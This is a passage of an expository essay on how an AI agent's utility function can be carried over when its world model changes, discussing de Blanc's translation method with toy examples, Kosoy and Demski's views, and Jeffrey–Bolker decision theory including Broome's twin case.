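| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to stand at the right end still wants to, as de Blanc hoped. His example is easy, though, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. For the agent that wanted to stand in cell 2, the middle of the longer corridor is worth about half as much as the new cell 2. We can't tell from how the agent moves along the corridor whether its developers would have wanted this.

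De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the four old cells, each of which returns to itself at least 85 per cent of the time. But the middle new cell returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time, and usually ends up as one of the neighbouring cells.

### Ties and hidden averages

A simpler example, added here, has two best maps. In the old model, a sealed box contains a coin, and the agent wants it to show heads. The coin turns over whenever the agent shakes the box and otherwise stays as it is, and the agent can't see inside. In the new model, the box contains a magnet that points up or down, and shaking always reverses it. We can match "up" with heads and "down" with tails, or the other way round. Both maps reproduce all movements and observations exactly, but the first gives "up" a utility of 1 and the second gives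 it 0. A map that divided each new state evenly between heads and tails would do worse, because it would make the effect of shaking seem uncertain. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states, so his criterion gives no reason to prefer either of the two best maps.

Even a unique map can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to list the old model's states. Suppose the old model distinguishes a genuine painting, with utility 1, from a forgery, with utility 0. The agent can't tell them apart, and nothing it does changes one into the other. The new model has only one state, "a painting". If φ maps this state to the genuine painting with probability p, the mismatch for each action is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 1/2. The new state therefore has utility 1/2, even if the agent was almost sure that the painting was genuine.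 If the old model had listed two kinds of forgery, φ would give each of the three old states probability 1/3, and the new state would have utility 1/3. De Blanc's total counts every old state equally, so the list of states acts as a base measure, as it did in the penalties for side effects.

Weighting the old states by the agent's beliefs would remove this problem but would not break the tie between the two maps for the magnet. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

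### Utility in the agent's own concepts

In a discussion with Demski, Kosoy proposed defining utility in an everyday description of the world. An agent that cares about people would have a model of what a person is, and would use physics as a more detailed account of how people and other things behave. A new theory of particles would then change the agent's predictions without changing what its utility function is about. Demski doubted that human values fit a single everyday description, because people move between descriptions that mention different things, and reconciling what they value in each may take endless philosophical work. Kosoy answered that this is a fact about people, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that an AI should learn how they change.

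Propositions can serve the same purpose. An agent that values being at the right end of the corridor can keep this proposition when it discovers a fifth cell. It doesn't need to translate its utilities, but it needs to know which new state makes the proposition true. For the agent that controls a temperature, this means judging how probable a certain temperature is given a quantum description of the room. The problem now concerns the agent's beliefs rather than its utilities, so evidence can help. Evidence would not help the agent with the sealed box, because "the coin shows heads" is false whichever way the magnet points.

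*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) defends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a description of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It argues that a theory should include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about itself, and leave out everything the agent thinks impossible. Savage's theory meets neither requirement. Its agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and it must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including ones it may think impossible, such as an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign a probability to "I will pick up the pen" just as it can to any other proposition.

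Treating acts as propositions is also controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that the philosopher Isaac Levi thinks probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz consider them meaningful and often necessary for deliberation. A more familiar complaint concerns acts that are evidence of things they don't cause. Broome describes a player and her twin, who think alike. Each must act nicely or nastily. The player gets 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only she is nasty, and 0 if only she is nice. If the twins make the same choice nine times out of ten, "I act nicely" has desirability 4.5 and "I act nastily" has desirability 1.6. Yet the player's choice doesn't cause her twin's, and she gains more by being nasty whatever her twin does.

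Broome answers that desirability measures how good it would be for a proposition to be true, and that the player would rightly be pleased to learn that she was going to be nice. Whether she should choose to be nice is a further question. Herrmann and colleagues similarly distinguish a framework for describing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing acts, and note that Jeffrey's framework can be combined with a rule that counts only what an act causes. They don't claim to have solved every problem about agents that are part of their world. One of the three thinks the theory needs more than its usual tools to represent how an agent comes to see itself as having control over something.
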